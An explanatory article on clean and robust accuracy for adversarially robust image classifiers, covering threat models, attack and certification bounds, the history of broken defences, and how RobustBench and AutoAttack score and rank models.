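# Clean accuracy and robust accuracy as the standard measures of robust image classifiers, and their use in leaderboards such as RobustBench

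## What do clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure?

Researchers report both clean accuracy and robust accuracy for image classifiers built to withstand small changes to their inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every change an attacker is allowed to make. RobustBench, the most widely used public ranking of such models, orders them by robust accuracy and also lists clean accuracy, which it calls "standard accuracy".

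An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. Developers fit the network to a training set of labelled pictures, then measure it on a test set of labelled pictures not used in training. Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Its test set holds 10,000 pictures.

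A network trained in the ordinary way does well on that test. The one RobustBench lists for comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Its robust accuracy is 0%, because for every picture the network labels correctly, attack software finds a slight alteration, usually too faint for a person to notice, that produces a wrong label. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example.

### What the attacker may do

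Robust accuracy is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is often to cause any wrong label, though in malware detection the only error that matters may be labeling a malicious program as harmless. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, assumes a white-box attacker.

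The threat model defines the attacker's capabilities by limiting the size of the change to the picture. The change, δ, is a list of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to the picture. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value of its entries. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the threat model permits.

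The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can therefore change all 3,072 values in an image at once, raising or lowering each by up to eight of the original steps, or about 3.1% of the full range.

RobustBench also keeps a CIFAR-10 list with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows a different set of changes. If images had only two values, the ℓ2 budget would allow changes within a circle around each image, and the ℓ∞ budget would allow changes within a square. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker could shift a single value by half its range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, but could shift every value equally by only about 2.3/255. Hagai and Weiss (2024) point out in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*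 that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to √d · 8/255, where d is the number of values. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

The budget has to be small because an attack is supposed to leave the image's correct label unchanged. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, which nobody could label. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier work, on the understanding that the true label stays the same. At 8/255 the label mostly stays correct, although Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate from a small study with human viewers that roughly a tenth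 of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

### The two formulas

Take N test pictures xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to x, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then, with small changes to the notation of Hagai and Weiss:

clean accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

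Because the second formula takes the minimum over all permitted δ, a picture scores 1 only if the classifier labels it correctly for every one of them, and 0 otherwise. The unchanged picture (δ = 0) is included, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Hagai and Weiss illustrate the difference with four points and two straight-line classifiers. Both lines classify all four points correctly, so both have 100% clean accuracy. One line cuts through the circle of permitted changes around one point, so its robust accuracy is 75%.

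### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Clean accuracy can be computed in one run through the test set, but robust accuracy can't, because each image has too many possible altered versions to check. Even if the attacker may change each value only by whole steps, 17 settings for each of 3,072 values give up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single image. Some methods are faster than brute force, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it in polynomial time. Researchers therefore compute bounds on robust accuracy instead of its exact value.

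An attack gives the upper bound on robust accuracy. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and works out which way to change each pixel value to raise the network's loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. It takes a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. If the search ends in a wrong label, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If it fails, the picture counts as correct, but a harmful δ may still exist, because there may be stronger attacks that nobody has discovered, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

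Measured robust accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy against several attacks. Its accuracy was 56.1% against an attack that takes a single large step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. The network was the same in each test, so the drop came from the attacks getting better at finding changes that fool it. RobustBench now lists the entry from that paper at 44.04%, measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

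A certificate supplies the lower bound on robust accuracy. To certify a picture, a verifier tries to prove that no harmful change exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes one simple technique, interval bound propagation. It replaces each input value with the whole range the attacker could give it and pushes these ranges through the network layer by layer. This produces a box that contains every output the attacker could cause. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in the box, the picture is provably robust. However, the box also contains outputs that no real change could produce, so a failed proof doesn't show that a harmful change exists. Exact verifiers avoid this looseness, but their running time can grow exponentially.

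Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, put the two bounds together:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between the two bounds can be wide. In one of their examples, a network for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, one verifier certified 22% of the inputs. Adding a second verifier raised that to 36%, while the upper bound was 48%. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods designed for certification, reports a much wider gap. An adversarially trained MNIST network kept 98.95% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.1, but almost none of its answers could be certified. A network trained for certification had 98.58% accuracy under attack and 98.52% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.06 percentage points.

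RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list has one entry with both bounds on robust accuracy. Its provable accuracy, the lower bound, is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, the upper bound, is 32.64%, a difference of 40 test images. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues chose to rank by upper bounds alone because certificates often badly understate the robustness of networks not trained to be certifiable. A leaderboard's "robust accuracy" is therefore accuracy under the attacks people have tried, and it can fall when someone tries a better one.

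### Adversarial training

Most models near the top of the list owe their robustness to adversarial training, which is training on pictures that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem: min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where θ stands for the network's weights, L for its loss and E for the average over pictures and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging change to each picture, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It uses the loss because accuracy jumps between 0 and 1 and so gives no direction in which to adjust the weights or the pictures. PGD may miss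 the worst change here too, so adversarial training pushes down a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training pushes down an upper bound, as Melis and colleagues explain. With the usual ten attack steps, a training iteration takes nine times as much computation as a regular one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

### One model on 10,000 pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained the model that led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 in April 2026. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. Of the 10,000 test pictures, it therefore classifies 9,368 correctly without an attack and 7,371 correctly under attack.

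| What happens to the picture | Pictures | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 632 | 6.32% |
| Right at first, wrong under attack | 1,997 | 19.97% |
| Right under every attack tried | 7,371 | 73.71% |

The model classifies 9,368 pictures correctly without an attack, and the attacks make it misclassify 1,997 of those. The attack success rate among initially correct pictures is 1,997 / 9,368, or about 21.3%. One minus robust accuracy is larger, at 26.29%, because it also includes the 632 pictures the model gets wrong without an attack. Mistaking 21.3% for the overall failure rate would give a robust accuracy of 78.7%, which is five points too high.

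Carlini and colleagues mention that some papers call an altered picture an adversarial example only if the model classified the original correctly, while others do not require this. The choice matters most for models with low clean accuracy, because the attack success rate excludes pictures that a model already gets wrong. RobustBench's certified entry labels fewer than half the clean pictures correctly and has an attack success rate of 27.0%. The eighth-ranked model on the same list has 95.23% clean accuracy, 68.06% robust accuracy and an attack success rate of 28.5%. By attack success rate alone, the certified network would look slightly better, even though it gets fewer than half as many pictures right under attack. Robust accuracy avoids this problem by dividing by the whole test set.

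### Worst case and average case

Fog, sensor noise and image compression also damage pictures, but nobody chooses that damage to fool a particular network. The natural measure of robustness to it is therefore an average over types of damage, whereas robust accuracy uses a minimum. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y ). This is the probability that the network f still labels a test picture x correctly after damage c, averaged over types of damage according to roughly how often each occurs in the world.

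A network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had 94.85% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they instead altered each pixel value at random by up to 0.03, which is close to 8/255, the label stayed right 97.64% of the time for images the network had originally classified correctly, or about 92.6% over the whole test set.

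The choice of measure can also change which network looks better. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), with a perturbation budget of 8/255, an ordinary network scored higher than a network trained against PGD attacks on clean images (94.38% versus 84.38%) and under random noise (91.31% versus 84.15%), but much lower under a PGD attack (1.25% versus 47.07%).

Geometry accounts for much of the gap. Suppose that the boundary between two labels is a flat surface some distance from the picture. An attacker changes the picture directly towards the boundary, while a random change in thousands of dimensions is mostly parallel to it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the noise they tolerate grows as √d times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of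 values in the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Real networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the resistance to random noise persists as long as the curvature is limited.

Averages are also far easier to measure. According to Carlini and colleagues, a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average directly, rather than only bound it. But random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. In their example, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails on one random input in a billion.

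## Why did accuracy under attack become the headline number?

Researchers first measured adversarial robustness by looking for the smallest change to each picture that would fool the network and averaging the sizes of those changes. Within about five years, this measure gave way to accuracy at a fixed budget, the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each one by up to a set amount. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues wrote in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2018) that most work used fixed-budget accuracy.

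### From distance to accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a picture x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 length that made the network give that label. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label, trying different weights to find the smallest change that worked.

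The attack succeeded on every image, so accuracy under attack was 0% for every network and could not be used to compare them. The average distance between the original and altered images did vary. On MNIST it ranged from 0.058 for a small neural network with 1.64% test error to 0.14 for a heavily constrained linear classifier with 20% test error, so the least accurate model appeared the most robust by this measure.

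A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Because the size of the change is fixed in advance, the natural result to report is how often the attack works. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network without a defence misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, while a similar network trained partly on such pictures misclassified 17.9%.

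Researchers continued to measure robustness as a distance for some time after that. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) divided the ℓ2 length of the smallest label-changing perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image, and defined a classifier's robustness as the average of this ratio over images. Their attack treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

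Their results also exposed a weakness in ranking networks by distance, because the order depends on how close the attack comes to the true minimum. They compared two networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. DeepFool estimated that CaffeNet tolerated changes of 0.27% of the picture's length and GoogLeNet only 0.19%. The fast gradient sign method gave 3.5% and 4.7%, which reverses the order. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, then measured eight ImageNet networks with three attacks that need little computation and concluded that more accurate networks are more robust. DeepFool's estimates suggested the opposite, since GoogLeNet was the more accurate of its pair, though two networks are too few to settle the question.

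Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that earlier attacks had made classifiers look more robust than they were. Their ℓ2 attack, and another that limits the number of changed pixels, found perturbations 2 to 10 times smaller than the best published attacks had found. They also tested defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. In its initial evaluation, distillation had cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

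Mądry and colleagues then used the same fixed budget for training and testing. Their MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, had 98.8% clean accuracy, 95.6% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD repeated from 20 random starting points. They published these accuracies in a table, with the unattacked result in the top row, and invited other researchers to attack the networks.

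### What accuracy had in its favour

Robust accuracy matches the min-max objective of adversarial training. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average worst-case loss is one minus robust accuracy. But this match also means that researchers usually test a model at the perturbation size used in its training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at a perturbation size of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply at sizes just above that.

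Both measures can be computed from r(x), the size of the smallest change to picture x that produces a wrong label, which is 0 if the label is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of pictures with r(x) > ε. The older measure is the average of r(x), which equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. A few pictures with very large r(x) can raise that average a lot. If nine pictures out of ten fail at 0.01 and the tenth fails only at 1, the average is 0.109, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05 is only 10%. A network on which every picture fails at 0.08 has a lower average but 100% robust accuracy at the same budget.

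Measuring accuracy under attack also doesn't require finding the smallest change that fools the classifier, because any wrong label within the budget will do. This advantage was limited, since by 2015 DeepFool could approximate the smallest change for a CIFAR-10 picture in about 1.1 seconds on a laptop, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues needed more than 50. Weak attacks overstate accuracy just as they overstate distance. But accuracy handles failed attacks more cleanly, because the picture counts as correct, while an average distance has no value to enter for it. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, the fast gradient sign method reached a randomly chosen target label on only 51% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and its average distance covers only those.

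Comparison between papers is a better argument, though it took more than a change of measure. On MNIST alone, five groups reported robustness in five ways:

| Work | What the number measures | Result on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Average root-mean-square change per pixel | 0.058 to 0.14 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Error rate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 | 89.4%; 17.9% after adversarial training |
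| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Average ℓ2 length of the change, relative to the picture | 0.11 and 0.20 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Average ℓ2 length of the change, for a random target label | 1.76 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 89.3% |

Some of these figures can be converted to the same measure. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so a root-mean-square change of 0.058 is an ℓ2 length of about 1.6, close to Carlini and Wagner's figure. But the error rates at 0.25 can't be compared directly with the accuracy at 0.3, even though both use a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Accuracies became comparable only once researchers settled on the same budgets, and even then only if their attacks were equally strong.

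Finally, robust accuracy and clean accuracy are percentages of the same test set, so readers can compare them. Agarwal and colleagues objected that readers can learn very little from robust accuracy about how large a perturbation an attack needs. The figure depends as much on the chosen perturbation budget as on the network. In their example, an ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 77.14% on clean images to 35.2% under the fast gradient sign method when the largest allowed change was 0.3/256, and to 15.19% when it was 0.75/256.

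### Why report clean accuracy too?

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is useless, but no perturbation changes its answer. Its robustness is therefore infinite under DeepFool's definition, and an attacker who starts from correctly labelled pictures never succeeds. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks similarly ended up predicting one fixed class, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

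Robust accuracy is already low for a classifier that gives every picture the same label. On CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test pictures, such a classifier scores 10% with or without an attack. Clean accuracy is reported as well mainly because most inputs may never be attacked. Carlini and colleagues argue that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

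If attackers alter a share p of the inputs, a classifier's overall accuracy is (1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, and 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy with adversarial training. Even if the ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, it would have higher overall accuracy than the adversarially trained one until attacks made up about 15% of inputs. The threshold is lower if errors under attack do more harm than other errors.

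Clean accuracy also exposes defences that work by rejecting inputs. A system that rejects every picture as suspicious never misclassifies an attacked one, so Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to show how much clean accuracy falls as the system rejects more pictures.

### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

For years the inventors of a defence usually chose the attacks that tested it, and the accuracy they reported often dropped sharply under stronger attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. These were the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, plus one method for detecting adversarial examples. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an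 attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

They needed a different technique for each way of hiding the gradient:

- Some defences pass the picture through an operation that has no usable slope. The attacker runs the real operation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation only cleans up the picture slightly, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing.
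- Others transform the picture at random, so that each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group runs a long optimisation loop on the picture first, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the picture in terms of other variables and searches over those.

Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy and two more to 5% and 9%. The last, on MNIST, kept 55%. Three of these seven figures are for the defence without the adversarial training its inventors had proposed adding. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, in line with its original claim, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget. These results help explain why adversarial training became the standard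 approach.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including single-step attacks that beat iterative ones and random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks fail. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this habit in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences obfuscate their gradients without showing the signs.

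In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist but warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item. Above all, they ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence. They also ask other papers to quote 80% when a later attack lowers a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from three leading conferences, although almost all came with an adaptive evaluation. Most were no more robust than an undefended or baseline model.

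The tools for these attacks already existed. Researchers had often tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence, or had maximised a loss that poorly predicted whether the label would change. Some had added adversarial training to their defence but generated the training images with a weak attack, and the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

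Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen examples to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. The ICLR study came closer to covering every defence, but only for one conference in one year. Both support the conclusion that a robust accuracy measured only by a defence's inventors deserved little trust, even when they had followed the recommended procedure.

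### Averaging over attacks

Tests could still be flawed when one group ran them on many defences. DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019, ran many attacks against many defences. Carlini (2019) found in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that it had created the adversarial examples on undefended networks and then reused them on the defended ones, so no attack had access to the defence it was testing.

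DEEPSEC also scored each defence by averaging its results over attacks. A real attacker would use whichever attack works, so a defence that stops nine attacks but fails against the tenth is broken. The average also mixed threat models. Carlini explains that a score of 60% meant that an attacker who picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45%, and ℓ0, the number of changed pixels, 5%) and then a random attack for that norm would fail 60% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this average ranked another defence above the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, even though stronger attacks had shown that adversarial training was more robust under every norm.

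Accuracy under the single most effective attack can still overstate robust accuracy. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 30 pictures out of 100, and a second fools it on a different 30. Accuracy is 70% under each attack and on average, but the classifier gets only 40 pictures right under both. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture before averaging, which follows the definition of robust accuracy.

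DEEPSEC also contained plain errors. It reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on an MNIST network where Carlini's implementation reached 66%. It allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.6, enough to turn any picture grey. It also made a single-step attack look stronger than its iterative version, with success rates of 39% and 16.3%, because the first rate covered only 134 pictures (about 52 successes) and the second covered all 1,000 (163 successes).

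### The demand for a standard test

By the time Croce and colleagues proposed RobustBench, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Checking each one was slow. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Contests at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018 had compared defences directly, but only those that existed by the deadline. The RobustML website collected claims about defences and outside evaluations of them, but it ran no attacks of its own and depended on volunteers, who tested too few of the defences.

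A useful comparison required someone other than the inventor to test every model with the same strong attacks and the same perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so no fixed test could fully evaluate every defence. As a compromise, Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entry in RobustBench, restrict the kinds of defence they accept, and lower a model's score if anyone finds a better attack.

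## How does RobustBench compute and rank its scores?

RobustBench measures robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets with AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings that need no tuning for each model. The attacks run one after another, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. An image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

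Croce and colleagues give a small example in the software's documentation, using 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and a shortened version of AutoAttack. The network labels 46 of the 50 correctly. One attack makes it mislabel 19 of those, leaving 27. Another attack, run on the remaining 27, makes it mislabel one more, so robust accuracy is 26/50, or 52%. The full AutoAttack took 1.6 to 15.1 hours on one graphics processor for the four models that Croce and colleagues timed. Evaluating weak models takes less time because fewer of their pictures reach the later attacks.

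### The four attacks

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which heavily affects its results. APGD runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε, twice the perturbation budget. It checks its progress after 22 steps, then after 41, 57, 70 and so on at shrinking intervals. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the previous check and the highest loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. This lets APGD explore the permitted region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

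In this opening run, the loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The network computes p as e^(z_y) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j, where z_j is its raw score for label j and y is the correct label. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is so small that the computer may round it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

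A network can get into this state without being any more robust. If all its scores are multiplied by 100, each picture's label stays the same, attacked or not, but p moves much closer to 1. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy. APGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores cut its accuracy to 41.16%.

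That loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being the usual name for the raw scores. If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ are the scores from highest to lowest, then:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator contains the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, so the loss is positive only when the classifier predicts the wrong label. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the number cancels in the fraction. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the constant drops out of the differences. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first label correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With scores of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, whereas p rises from 0.87 to a number that the computer rounds to 1.

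AutoAttack's second attack is APGD with a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong label t:

targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator differs because the original one would keep the loss at −1 whenever the correct label ranked first and t ranked third. APGD takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original picture. These are all the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

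The next attack is FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack. Like DeepFool, it looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which approximates only the boundary between the correct label and one wrong label, so the computation per run does not grow with the number of labels. It tries nine wrong labels, with 100 iterations for each.

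Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and uses the network's output scores to decide which changes to keep, for up to 5,000 queries. A picture that survives AutoAttack has withstood 1,900 iterations of gradient-based search and 5,000 queries of random search.

Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 networks show why they combined such different methods. One is the adversarially trained network from the 50-picture example, and the other uses a defence called k-Winners-Take-All.

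| Attack | Adversarially trained network | k-Winners-Take-All network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.69% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 59.54% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 60.12% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 20.44% |
| All four | 59.53% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, APGD with the targeted DLR loss finds nearly all the successful adversarial examples, and the other three attacks together add one picture in 10,000. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB fails on every picture, and the attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds most often. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the models' developers had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten points in 13 cases. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the developers, who had run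 PGD from 180 starting points.

### The boards and their columns

RobustBench has four leaderboards for attacks with a norm budget and separate ones for accuracy on images with simulated fog, noise and similar damage. The CIFAR leaderboards use all 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes. AutoAttack would take too long on the 50,000 images normally used for ImageNet testing, so RobustBench uses the same random sample of 5,000 for every model.

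In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, including the vanilla model, and none dated from later than 2024. The tables published with the software in May 2026 had the same leader. The standings on the four boards were:

| Board | Budget | Test pictures | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Runner-up's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
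| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 5,000 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 59.56% |

Scores on the main board rose considerably before progress stopped. The model that led in 2021, with 66.56%, ranked eleventh in April 2026.

Each row of the leaderboard lists a model's rank, clean accuracy and architecture, along with its paper's title and venue. One column gives the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, and another gives the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. RobustBench ranks the models by the best known figure. Where the two figures differ, a note under the title names the attack that produced the best known one.

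The notes also record departures from the standard test. Seven entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board use a budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255, so their test is slightly easier. An "extra data" column marks models trained on additional images, and Croce and colleagues call such training a clear advantage for both accuracies. Models whose only additional images are synthetic are not marked. The leader, for example, has no mark, although its developers trained it on 300 million synthetic images.

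The remaining column warns that AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. Its origin lies in the k-Winners-Take-All case below.

### Who may enter

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence, which correspond to the three ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had to work around.

- The network's gradients must not be zero for most inputs. Rounding the pixel values coarsely, for instance, leaves a gradient attack with nothing to follow, and attacks that do without gradients are usually weaker.
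- The network must give the same output every time it sees the same picture. With a random component, the label may change from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop on the picture before answering, because computing gradients through such a loop is very slow or impractical.

AutoAttack can handle some of the excluded defences. Croce and Hein used adapted versions of it in nine tests of randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step in three of them, and always found lower accuracy than the models' inventors had reported. But averaging is sometimes not enough, and Croce and colleagues preferred reliable scores to a leaderboard open to every defence. They acknowledge that the restrictions could discourage research on the excluded defences, and they plan to lift them if reliable standard tests appear.

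A new entry also needs a public paper and a checkpoint, the file that holds the trained network's weights. Developers may share the checkpoint privately with the maintainers, who then run AutoAttack themselves. Developers who don't share one can submit their own AutoAttack result for a temporary entry marked "unverified", which the maintainers may later remove. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can submit the lower score through a form in the project's repository.

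### Two scores that fell

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output can change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to which changes would cause a misclassification. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but it was 18.50% when measured with AutoAttack.

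Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the score by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, a known warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Random search can also fail through bad luck, so they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. An adaptive attack on a different k-Winners-Take-All network, which was also adversarially trained, reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

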